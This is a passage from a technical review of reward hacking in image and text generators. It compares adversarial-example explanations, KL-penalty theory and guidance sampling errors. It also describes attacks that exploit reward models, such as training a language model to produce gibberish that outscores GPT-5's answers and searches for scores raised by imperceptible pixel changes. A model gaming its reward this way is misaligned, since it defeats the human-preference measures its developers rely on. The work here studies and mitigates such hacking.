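A cure for reward hacking should give better images at the same training reward. As a rough check, the table's scores for plain DRaFT and plain ReFL can be joined by a straight line. AlignProp with the remedy reaches an HPSv2.1 of 32.02, which corresponds on that line to a PickScore of 21.49 and an ImageReward of 0.55. Its actual scores are 21.53 and 0.53. DRaFT with the remedy is also close to the line on PickScore and a little below it on ImageReward. By these two measures, the remedy mostly moved the generators further along the line that plain training already follows.

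One comparison on the larger generator SDXL is more favourable to the remedy. ReFL with the remedy and DRTune without it reach similar HPSv2.1 scores, 32.66 and 32.36, but ReFL has the higher PickScore, 23.08 compared with 22.78. This gap may come from other differences between the two methods. A better test would be to train the same method with and without the remedy, stop both runs at the same training reward, and have people compare the images.

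Kim and Sim could reply that a sharp reward slows training as well as encouraging reward hacking. If the gradient points in a different useless direction for every image, the updates partly cancel, and smoothing would raise the training reward and the other scores together. This is plausible, but slow training is a different problem from reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A more ordinary explanation is better generalization, since Kim and Sim measured HPSv2.1 on test prompts and sharpness-aware minimization is meant to improve performance on data outside the training set.

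### Which half of the remedy does the work

Kim and Sim also tried the two shifts separately. With AlignProp, the image shift alone raised HPSv2.1 to 30.98, the weight shift alone to 31.56, and both together to 32.02. Each shift alone gives most of the gain, so the two seem to have largely the same effect. The image result is more surprising because the shift is so tiny, and it gives some support to the account based on sharp rewards.

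Other results fit this pattern less well. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, either shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83. On Stable Diffusion 3, plain DRTune scored 31.31 on HPSv2.1, compared with 31.50 for the image shift alone and 32.01 for the weight shift alone. The combination scored 31.86 in the main results. So on this newer generator, the weight shift, which has the weaker connection to adversarial examples, accounts for all of the improvement in the training reward.

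The size of the image shift also mattered. On Stable Diffusion 3, a radius of 0.1 gave 31.20, slightly worse than no shift. That radius is 35 times shorter than the same one-level shift over a 512-pixel picture, and Stable Diffusion 3's pictures have four times as many values. If the remedy works only with tiny neighbourhoods, it can't be protecting the generator directly against changes just too small for a person to see.

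The remedy doesn't simply limit how much tuning changes the generator. With it, the FID (a distance between two collections of images) between the tuned and untuned generators' images fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose slightly, from 89 to 93, for DRTune. Both methods also reached higher training rewards with the remedy.

Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, trained by ReFL and DRTune with and without the remedy. Images made with the remedy won 57% to 65% of the comparisons on looks and 57% to 68% on how well the image matched its prompt. All eight results favour the remedy, which is decent evidence that it helps, though Kim and Sim call the study too small for firm conclusions. The study also left out AlignProp and DRaFT, the two methods they describe as mildly hacked, so we don't know whether people would notice hacking in those methods'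 images or see the remedy remove it.

### How small a change raises an image score

The adversarial account makes a more basic claim that can be checked without training a generator, as Ganz and Elad (2024) did for CLIP in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*. On a benchmark of requested image edits, they used CLIP to score how well each image matched the text describing the edited version. Changing the pixels by at most 2/255, or two levels in an 8-bit file, raised the scores of bad images and lowered those of good ones.

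| Image | CLIP | CLIP after attack | Robust CLIP | Robust CLIP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited as requested | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Not edited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

Making the requested edit raised the CLIP score by 0.029. Altering the unedited image by at most two levels raised it by 0.081, nearly three times as much. After the attack, even noise scored as well as a real edit. For CLIP at least, imperceptible changes can raise the score more than the improvement it is supposed to measure.

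The robust version, CLIP-JEM, is a CLIP model that Ganz and Elad trained further on two kinds of altered input. They searched for small alterations that lowered the score of a correctly captioned image, and trained the network to score the altered image highly. They also started from random noise, used the network's gradient to raise its score for a caption, and trained the network to give the resulting image a low score. In effect, they repeatedly let an optimizer exploit the reward and then corrected the reward. After this training, the attack raised the score of an unedited image by only about 0.005, roughly a quarter of the increase from making the requested edit.

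Starting from noise and following CLIP-JEM's gradient, without a separate generator, also produces recognizable pictures, while the same search with ordinary CLIP does not. The gradient of a robust score apparently points towards changes that people can see and understand, which is desirable in a reward that trains a generator.

Kim and Sim considered a robust reward model impractical because adversarial training needs larger networks and more labelled data. Ganz and Elad's work on CLIP-JEM suggests that these requirements may be manageable, since they started from an existing CLIP model and needed only captioned images. However, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that its adversarially trained versions of CLIP classified unaltered images less accurately than the original.

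These measurements don't test reward hacking directly. Fine-tuning on human preferences may or may not have removed CLIP's weaknesses from PickScore and HPSv2. The attack also changes each pixel freely, which a generator may be unable to do. A direct test would train the same diffusion model against an ordinary preference reward and against an adversarially trained one of equal accuracy. If the adversarial account is right, most of the hacking should disappear with the adversarially trained reward. If the generator still produces garish or deformed images, something else is causing them.

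### Smoothing the score and retraining the reward

Kim and Sim drew partly on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's outputs. They suggest averaging the reward over such noise instead of looking for the worst neighbour, but did not try it. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) had already smoothed an image-quality metric by taking the median score of the noisy copies.

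Median smoothing has a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, no alteration of length σ can move the median outside the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy scores. But the one-level shift has length 3.5, so covering it would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 on pixel values that run only from 0 to 1, which would hide the picture. Less noise could still help in practice, though without the guarantee for this shift.

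Later work has applied the averaging idea during generation. *Flat-Consensus Diffusion for Robust Data Reshaping under Noisy Evaluator* (2026), which is about reshaping data rather than images, averages the predicted reward over a Gaussian neighbourhood at each denoising step. It states that the errors must behave like noise rather than a systematic bias. Averaging removes a narrow spike in the reward because most of the neighbours score lower, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours strong colours, because every close neighbour of an oversaturated image is also oversaturated and scores about as well.

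That condition is a problem for the adversarial account, since oversaturation is one of the most common signs of hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found it in a generator that learned only from the scores of HPSv2, the reward Kim and Sim trained on. The images became severely oversaturated around step 160 while the score kept rising. In *FAIL* (2026), training a generator on the gradient of HPSv3 produced both oversaturation and unnatural fine-grained artefacts. Smoothing might remove the artefacts but leave the oversaturation.

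Several other projects compare hacked images to adversarial examples. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) says they resemble attacks on the reward model, and tries to prevent them by keeping the generator's weights near their starting values and using more rewards. Ye and colleagues blame gradient methods for exploiting imperceptible high-frequency artefacts (very fine patterns), though they add that the result is visible damage and collapsed textures. Their own method searches only the coarse part of the initial noise, which has 1/256 of the dimensions at their default setting. It also uses no gradients, so either change could explain any reduction in hacking.

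Others update the reward model during training, as Ganz and Elad did for CLIP, but they use a generator instead of a pixel search. Mao and colleagues compare the average score of the generated images with that of a set of high-quality reference images. If the generated images score higher, the researchers treat this as a sign of hacking and retrain the last two layers of PickScore to tell the two sets apart. In 70% of comparisons, people preferred the appearance of the resulting images to that of images from ordinary PickScore training. *SHIFT* (2026) also updates the reward model alongside a video generator.

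These methods are "adversarial" in the sense that a generator competes with a network that learns to recognize its outputs. They don't test small alterations, and the reward model can learn to penalize garish colours as easily as invisible patterns, so their success is compatible with either explanation of hacking. Mao and colleagues also took their reference images from Qwen-Image, a different image generator, so part of the improvement may come from imitating its pictures.

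Developers can also address known failures one by one. Hong and colleagues found that generators trained on quite different rewards all drifted towards images with visible artefacts. They reduced the problem by adding ArtifactReward, a small reward model trained to recognize such artefacts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds a penalty for hacks its developers had observed. Both remedies require someone to be able to identify the failure.

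## The case that text rewards break just as badly

A text reward model takes whole tokens as input, so an optimizer can't change that input by a tiny amount and seldom has an exact gradient to follow. On the opposing view, this protects the reward very little. Text rewards look safer because a language model keeps writing mostly ordinary language while it trains, which is what the reward model has learned to judge. An optimizer that moved away from ordinary language should find errors as serious as those in image rewards.

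### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested this by forcing the optimizer out of ordinary language. They trained a language model on a reward model's scores, but used a fixed rule to replace the tokens it wrote before scoring the text. A fluent reply therefore reached the reward model as nonsense, and training changed the language model until the nonsense scored well. The optimizer received only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, and no KL penalty kept the language model near its starting point.

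Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also attacked a sister model built on Qwen. They tried two replacement rules, one that shuffles the vocabulary and one that looks up each token's number in a different model's vocabulary. The table gives average scores over 100 prompts and the share of outputs that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

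| Text | Llama-based reward model | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based reward model | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack, other vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 outputs of the shuffled attack scored higher than the corresponding GPT-5 answers, by an average of 26.3 points. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, a gap of that size corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 260 billion that the GPT-5 answer is better. The outputs are worthless. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog repeats programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

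Random nonsense scores badly. Before training, the shuffled replies averaged −18.15, even lower than random tokens. Even the best of eight random texts scored only about one point above the average. Similarly, random noise has little effect on image networks, while a directed search has a large effect. The search here had neither gradients nor continuous outputs, so a reward can fail severely without them.

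It is harder to tell whether the failure is as bad as in images, because the scores are on different scales. The exploit is also easier to spot, since anyone who read one of these outputs would reject it, whereas an image can gain undeserved reward and still look fine. But nobody reads most of the outputs during training, so the exploit can still go unnoticed.

### Odd answers that people can still read

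*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found exploits much closer to normal writing. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores above its average for ordinary answers but a second reward model scores very low. This disagreement suggests that the answer is unusual and probably bad.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that did well on an earlier version of the benchmark, and each had a different weakness. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the odd answer higher than an ordinary one but human judges preferred the ordinary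 one. By this standard, 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks succeeded, respectively, on about 50 pairs for each model, so size alone evidently doesn't remove the problem.

Ordinary training produced far fewer of these failures. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model against the same rewards for three times the optimal length, only 18% to 24% of its answers counted as successful attacks. In a simulated version of the experiment that used a large reward model as the gold reward, many over-trained answers were still good and had only minor quirks, such as too much formatting. The examples of hacked text in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) are also mild, with answers that are too wordy or too cautious. This fits the view that text rewards have serious errors that ordinary training mostly doesn't reach.

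The hidden errors still seem to matter for ordinary training. In each of two rounds, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the odd answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as the worse of each pair. After that their attack no longer worked, and a language model could train against the new reward for two to three times as many steps before its answers deteriorated.

However, one of their comparisons favours the claim about images. The closest text equivalent of an invisible change is replacing words with synonyms. In the simulated experiment, an established synonym attack never turned an answer with a very low gold reward into one with an above-average proxy reward, despite many attempts per prompt. On the three real reward models, it succeeded 13% to 20% of the time. Bukharin and colleagues point out that its designers were targeting weaker models and classifiers, which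 judge one text at a time.

### Words that match a label by chance

Swapping words for synonyms can easily fool those older classifiers. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) replaced roughly a tenth of the words in Yelp reviews with words of similar meaning. This cut a neural network's accuracy at labelling the reviews positive or negative from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. People classified the altered texts about as well as the originals. A spam filter that had rated one message as certain spam rated it 89% likely to be legitimate after changes such as "accepted" to "recognized" and "application" to "petition".

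Kuleshov and colleagues explain this by noting that a vocabulary is large and a training set is finite, so some words will appear more often under one label by chance. If "definitely" appears in more positive reviews than "certainly" does, a classifier will learn to treat "definitely" as a positive word. Swapping one for the other then changes the score but not the meaning. This explanation doesn't rely on gradients or continuity.

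Suppose that m tokens are equally common under both labels in reality, each with probability p, and that the training data contain D tokens. Call a token spurious if the logarithm of its observed frequency ratio exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of spurious tokens is then at least

m · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D) · (1/p − 1),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. For a rare token, σ is about 1/√n, where n is the number of times the token appears in the data. Take 50,000 such tokens and γ = 0.2, which means that a token seems 22% more common under one label than the other. If each token appears 10,000 times, practically none will be spurious. If each appears 100 times, at least 1,100 will be, and at 25 appearances the number rises to about 7,900.

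An attacker can combine many of these small errors in one text, much as an attack on an image combines many small pixel changes. Even a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word fell from 88% to 44.5% accuracy on the Yelp reviews.

The explanation covers only part of what Kuleshov and colleagues found. They also attacked networks that recognize genes, replacing about a tenth of the letters in a DNA sequence without changing the resulting protein. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 8.9%. DNA has only four letters and 64 three-letter words, so none of them is rare in 100,000 training sequences. The false genes were real ones with half their letters scrambled, and real genes may use some spellings more often than others, so the networks may have learned a real pattern instead. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that synonyms can differ for reasons other than chance.

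Nobody in these experiments tested reward models, but the same thing could happen to them. Human comparisons contain few examples of most tokens, so a token can appear in more of the preferred answers by chance, and it will then tend to raise the score. The outputs that fooled Zhang and colleagues' reward models are full of material that is rare in conversation, including code and mixed languages. Some repeat a reserved marker, a token that developers set aside for later use. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that many language models have special tokens like this that were never trained, and a network's response to such a token could be almost arbitrary.

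Rare tokens with fixed effects can't be the full explanation, though. If each one added a little to the score, longer gibberish would score steadily higher. Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs of their other-vocabulary attack and found no steady rise. Outputs cut to 1,792 tokens or fewer scored below the GPT-5 average, but between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens the score jumped from about 7 to more than 30. The reward model was apparently reacting to a particular long pattern, or to how it ended.

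### When a KL penalty is enough

The main reply is that an exploit does harm only if its reward outweighs the penalty for using it during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty is large enough to prevent this. It models the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error, and shows that the answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare under the reference model.

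A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, e^(at) times that chance goes to infinity for every a > 0. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some generator reaches the target within the limit. With light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the limit approaches zero.

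Suppose, for example, that the reference model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, so that it scores above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A generator that does so once in a thousand outputs gains at least about one point on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead scores above 10,000 once in ten thousand outputs, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to 0.0017 nats. Because scores can grow faster than the divergence needed to produce them at a given frequency, the generator can keep making its exploit more extreme and less frequent.

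This trick stops working if the tail is light, such as when the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t). A gain of one point then takes about 1 nat, whether the threshold is 1,000 or 10,000.

The result carries over to language models because a text is a sequence of tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the heavy tail comes from the error, a generator can have an enormous proxy reward and no more gold reward than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They produced it deliberately by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward. Even with a KL penalty whose strength adjusted automatically during training, the model ended up writing "the" over and over, with a proxy reward above a billion.

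They also prove a reassuring result. If the gold reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward as large as one likes. The formula for the reward-tilted distribution shows the reason:

exp(proxy/β) = exp(gold/β) · exp(error/β).

When the two parts are independent, the error factor doesn't change the distribution of the gold reward, so the optimum favours good outputs exactly as it would with a perfect reward.

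Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real rewards violate it. In one of their counterexamples, the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among mediocre outputs. The highest proxy scores then go to mediocre outputs with errors that raise their scores, so strong optimization selects mediocre outputs. They suggest that some dependence between error and quality explains why language models overoptimize even when rewards look light-tailed. Light tails therefore rule out one kind of disaster but not ordinary reward hacking.

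### A string that costs 1,340 nats

Kwa and colleagues then measured how heavy the tails of real text rewards are. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 2. The scores were close to a bell curve, which has light tails. The evidence from 30,000 strings of random tokens was less clear, but still consistent with light tails.

Sampling reveals little about outputs rarer than one in many thousands, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings directly. They used gradients to pick candidate token swaps and ran the search for 1,000 steps on strings of 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama 2's own texts, and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama 2.

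That is about 10 nats per token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and choosing uniformly among them would give 10.4 nats per token, so the string was nearly as improbable as one drawn at random. A generator that used it for 1% of its outputs would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by only 0.019. (Kwa and colleagues report 0.026, which doesn't match their own scores.) With the same KL divergence, a generator could instead produce only the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama 2's ordinary texts.

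The cost of an exploit follows from the reward-tilted distribution. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work through a simple case in which the reference model produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and the proxy reward scores them higher than good ones by a margin Δ. In terms of the KL penalty's strength β, the bad outputs take over when

Δ/β > log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

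For small ε, the right-hand side is the negative log-probability of the bad outputs, in nats. Multiplying it by β gives the margin an exploit needs.

| Exploit | Improbability in nats | Margin needed at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one ordinary reply in 20 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| A flaw in one reply in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| Best string of Kwa and colleagues | 1,340 | 134 |

The last exploit had a margin of 1.9, about a seventieth of what it needed. Training would favour it only if β were below 0.0014. But the reference model routinely writes wordy or over-cautious replies, so the reward model needs to overrate them only slightly for training to favour them. This may be why hacked text is usually dull and readable.

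The calculation for the single string is somewhat unfair to the opposing view, because ε is the total probability of all the bad outputs. If the reward model overrates a huge family of similar strings, ε is larger for the family than for any one member. Kwa and colleagues note that they searched only a tiny part of the space, so they can't exclude better or more probable exploits. But a family would need about e^1,200 equally probable members to reduce log(1/ε) from 1,340 nats to 140, and even then the exploit would require a margin of 14 at β = 0.1.

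### Why both results can hold

The gibberish from Zhang, Huo and colleagues gained 26 points, while the best string from Kwa and colleagues gained less than two. Points from different reward models are not comparable, but the first attack scored far above excellent answers and the second barely improved on a chat model's average. Some of this difference may be due to the reward models, which come from different developers and were trained on different data. Adv-RM found that even strong reward models have quite different weaknesses.

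The searches were also very different. Kwa and colleagues edited short strings, while Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained a language model to write up to 2,048 tokens. The model's other-vocabulary outputs beat the GPT-5 average only near full length, so a search limited to 133 tokens might well have missed that exploit.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives another example of how much an attack's success depends on the target and the search. It concerns process reward models, which score the steps of a solution to a problem. Adding 100 optimized tokens raised the score given by a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.237 to 0.954, but the same kind of attack raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.287 to 0.352. The smaller increase may reflect the attack as much as the larger model's robustness, since Zhang, Huo and colleagues broke an 8-billion-parameter model with a different search.

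The KL penalty is the most important difference. Zhang, Huo and colleagues turned it off and didn't report how probable their outputs would be under an ordinary language model. If each of 2,048 tokens added 10 nats to the KL term, as in the string of Kwa and colleagues, an output would add about 20,000 nats. At β = 0.1, its reward margin would have to exceed 2,000 points to outweigh the penalty, and its margin over GPT-5 was 26. Repetition makes text more predictable, so the true KL term is probably smaller. But for a 26-point margin to outweigh the penalty at that β, the KL term would have to average less than 0.13 nats per token, so the reference model would have to predict a typical token with 88% confidence. Text that loops endlessly could be that predictable, but a changing mixture of code and foreign words seems less likely to be.

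*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict this. It reports a version of the gibberish attack on the same Llama-based reward model, in which a KL penalty of β = 1 did not prevent the exploit. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the target reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

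But from the paper's description, the penalty seems to compare the language model with its own starting point, before its tokens take on new meanings. A fluent reply is probable under that reference model, and the gibberish it turns into receives no larger penalty than the reply itself. Penalizing the final text against a model of ordinary language would be a fairer test of whether the exploit survives. The evidence for harm is also weak, because the second reward model had to judge nonsense too.

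They propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises outputs that have become far more probable than before. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so using a very improbable string only 1% of the time cuts its penalty a hundredfold. The Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the ratio itself and then takes the logarithm. For the 1% generator of Kwa and colleagues, the KL divergence is 13 nats and this Rényi divergence is about 1,330 nats. In the gibberish experiment, the two reward models' scores rose together under the Rényi penalty until they levelled off. The same happened when Zhang, Li and colleagues made an ordinary text reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to a high power, whereas the second model's score collapsed under the KL penalty.

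Text rewards still contain errors, some large enough to rank nonsense above excellent answers. How easily those errors can be exploited depends on the reference model. The same is true for images, where a hidden pattern in the pixels would be easier to exploit the more often the reference model produced something like it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that several recent training runs for language models omit the KL penalty. The starting model still gives some protection in such a run, because a policy-gradient method can reinforce only what the model writes. Llama 2 would have to write about e^1,340 texts to produce the highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found once. Training could still reach a string like that gradually if each small step towards it raised the score, as happened with the bonus for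 "the".

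## The case that sampling errors and visible reward flaws are to blame

A bad image can get a high score for reasons other than adversarial examples. The procedure that steers a generator towards high rewards can overshoot, even when the reward is a smooth formula with no hidden weaknesses. A reward model can also score visible flaws too highly or fail to penalize them. If these causes account for most of the damage, protecting reward models against tiny changes to an image won't help much.

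### Steering by looking ahead

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, study guidance, which steers a generator while it makes an image and leaves its weights alone. The goal is the reward-tilted distribution, with λ = 1/β as the strength of the reward. At each step the sampler has a partly denoised image x and adds a push towards a better finished image. With a suitable noise schedule, the push that produces exactly the tilted distribution is proportional to the gradient of log h(x), where

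h(x) = average of exp( λ·r(X) ) over the finished images X that the generator could make from x.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real generator. Practical methods instead finish the image k times from the same x, each time with fresh noise, and use

ĥ(x) = (1/k) · [ exp(λ·r(X₁)) + … + exp(λ·r(X_k)) ].

Looking ahead takes a lot of compute, so k is often small. When k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push is just λ times the gradient of the reward for one possible outcome.

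This push tends to be too strong. The best outcomes dominate the exact average and have little room to improve, so the exact push is gentle when much of the noise remains. A single sample is usually a more ordinary outcome, further from the reward's peak, where the gradient is steeper.

The error has a simple formula if the data follow a bell curve and the reward is r(x) = −(x − a)², with its peak at a. Suppose the finished value has mean m and variance s, given the current x. Then, apart from constants,

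exact: log h(x) = −λ(m − a)² / (1 + 2λs)

one sample, on average: log ĥ(x) = −λ(m − a)².

The one-sample push is therefore too strong by a factor of 1 + 2λs. The factor is largest at the start, when the outcome is most uncertain, and falls to 1 as the image nears completion.

### Past the peak

Dandapanthula and Boffi solved for the final distribution. Let σ be the variance of the unguided outputs along one direction. The exact tilt moves the mean by a fraction 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ) of the distance to the peak and multiplies the variance by 1/(1 + 2λσ). One-sample guidance multiplies the variance by e^(−2λσ) and moves the mean by the fraction

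2√(λσ) · e^(−λσ) · ∫ e^(u²) du, with u running from 0 to √(λσ).

| λσ | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample | Variance left, exact | Variance left, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 1.26 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

When guidance is weak, the exact tilt and one-sample guidance nearly agree. At λσ = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the peak, while one-sample guidance moves it 8% past the peak and leaves less than half as much variance. The exact tilt can't overshoot at any λ, because the fraction of the distance it covers, 2λσ/(1 + 2λσ), is always less than 1.

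For example, if the unguided outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the reward peaks at 3 and λ = 1, the exact tilt has an average reward of −1.33 and a KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the unguided distribution. One-sample guidance raises the average reward to −0.19, but also raises the divergence to 5.8 nats. At β = 1, the penalty is one point per nat, so a 1.1-point gain in reward adds about 3.6 points of penalty.

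Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, meaning that the guided outputs over-optimize the reward and stray from the learned distribution, but they don't measure a loss of gold reward. If −(x − 3)² were the gold reward in this example, one-sample guidance would score higher on it than the exact tilt. Reward hacking in their sense can therefore happen with a perfect reward. Sampling from the exact tilt can still lose gold reward if the proxy is wrong.

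The overshoot could still make ordinary reward hacking worse, but only if the reward already contains errors. An exact tilt would need to be about 3.2 times as strong to shrink the variance to 0.14. At that strength, the relative probability of an output whose score is one point too high would rise by a factor of about 24, instead of 2.7. A developer who thinks the reward has a modest influence may therefore be exploiting its errors much more than intended.

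### More samples, or a weaker push at the start

Drawing more samples is a slow remedy. The push from k samples is a weighted average of their individual pushes, so the most extreme sample limits how far it can be from the average push. The most extreme of k draws from a bell curve typically lies no more than about √(2 log k) standard deviations from the mean. Dandapanthula and Boffi use this to prove that using k samples instead of one changes the outcome by at most a constant times √(log k), measured by the furthest that any output has to move.

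Going from 8 samples to 64 raises that limit by only 41%, and doubling the limit takes 4,096 samples. The constant in the theorem could be large, so a few samples could still help in some cases. But extra samples did not fix the problem in a simulation with Gaussian data.

Their own remedy, reward damping, divides the strength of the reward by the factor from the Gaussian formula:

λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ·s_t), with s_t = σ(1 − t)² / ( (1 − t)² + t²σ ).

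Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, the reverse of the earlier flow-model formula. With λ = σ = 1, guidance starts at a third of its full strength, reaches half at the midpoint and ends at full strength. For a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, this schedule recovers the exact tilt with only one sample per step. A constant reduction can't, because lowering λ to 0.44 throughout would give the correct mean but a variance of 0.41 instead of 0.33.

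Errors also arise without random sampling. Flow map reward guidance follows the generator's single deterministic path to a finished image and uses the reward's gradient there. In the Gaussian case, it never overshoots the peak, but with λ = σ = 1 it shrinks the variance to 0.002 of its original value.

### How much sampling error can explain

*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) traces the bias to taking the logarithm of an estimated average. It also notes that there is no bias when the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear, because the exact push and the average one-sample push are then identical. This makes the adversarial account hard to replace entirely with sampling error, since a linear reward is exactly where many small pixel changes add up to a large gain. The linear adversarial argument requires only that the reward have a slope, not the curvature that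 sampling error requires, so a generator could suffer from either problem without the other.

Takakura and colleagues also treat the one-sample push as less of a mistake. Their method follows the gradient of the expected reward, which the one-sample push equals on average when the reward is smooth. On 32 images for one prompt, it raised the average ImageReward of the generator FLUX.1-dev from 0.05 to 1.66, while a method that tries to estimate the exact push reached 0.45. They add a regularization term to limit drift away from ordinary images. When they optimized for blue images, the regularized version kept a higher ImageReward than the unregularized version at a given level of blueness. This suggests that the direction of the push is usable if something else limits how far it goes.

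Sampling errors can also make guidance too weak. The same approximation that squeezes outputs too tightly around a nearby peak can miss a better group of images altogether. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider outputs in two well-separated clusters, where every output in one scores one point more than every output in the other. With λ = 5, the exact tilt puts 99.3% of outputs in the better cluster. Guidance with any finite number of samples leaves half the outputs in each cluster, because the reward is flat within each one and so there is no gradient to follow. Running guidance eight times and keeping the best result raises the better cluster's share to 99.6%.

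Methods without gradients have biases of their own. One popular approach denoises many images in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. *Stein Guidance without Gradients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the error in the final distribution grows in proportion to n/N, for n rounds of copying and N images, so doubling the number of rounds requires twice as many images for the same accuracy. The paper's method instead generates complete guided images independently and accepts or rejects each one using a weight that corrects the bias. A useful experiment would be to run a corrected sampler with an ordinary image reward. If it came close to the exact tilt and the pictures still got worse, sampling error could not be the reason.

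A larger limitation is that all of this concerns guidance, while most of the famous failures come from fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights. The gradient method of Clark and colleagues and the policy-gradient method of Black and colleagues don't estimate h, so errors in estimating it can't explain their failures. A training run without a KL penalty also has no tilted distribution as its target, so its failures can't come from missing that target. Dandapanthula and Boffi leave the extension to fine-tuning open.

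### The test on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested whether damping works on real images using FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters. One reward was blueness, the average of the blue channel minus the averages of red and green. Ordinary guidance turned a scene with an artist and candles into a flat blue picture without either, and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Another reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere, which ordinary guidance raised by removing a welder from the frame. With the learned reward ImageReward, ordinary guidance left out an archaeologist's brush and did not split a scene as requested. Damped guidance kept all of these elements. It also did at least as well as guidance with eight samples, with an eighth of the computation per step.

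These failures are plainly visible, and the blueness and brightness rewards have no learned weights to attack. A reward that measures only blueness will favour a flat blue picture however accurate the sampler is, so adversarial examples aren't needed to explain that result.

The images are weaker evidence for the Gaussian theory, for several reasons:

- Blueness and brightness are both linear in the pixel values, which is the case without any bias when the data are Gaussian. Real images are not Gaussian and FLUX.1 works in a latent space, so some bias may remain, but the formula doesn't predict how much.
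- Dandapanthula and Boffi rescaled each gradient to length 1 before using it, for numerical stability. In the simplest Gaussian case, the length of the push is the only thing that is wrong.
- Damping mostly meant weaker guidance. In four of the six main tests they set λ = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the damping formula. The strength then starts at 33 and is still only 37 four-fifths of the way through. Ordinary guidance used 50 or 100. They did include comparisons at lower constant strengths, but most of those used 50.
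- They made four images per condition and compared them by eye.

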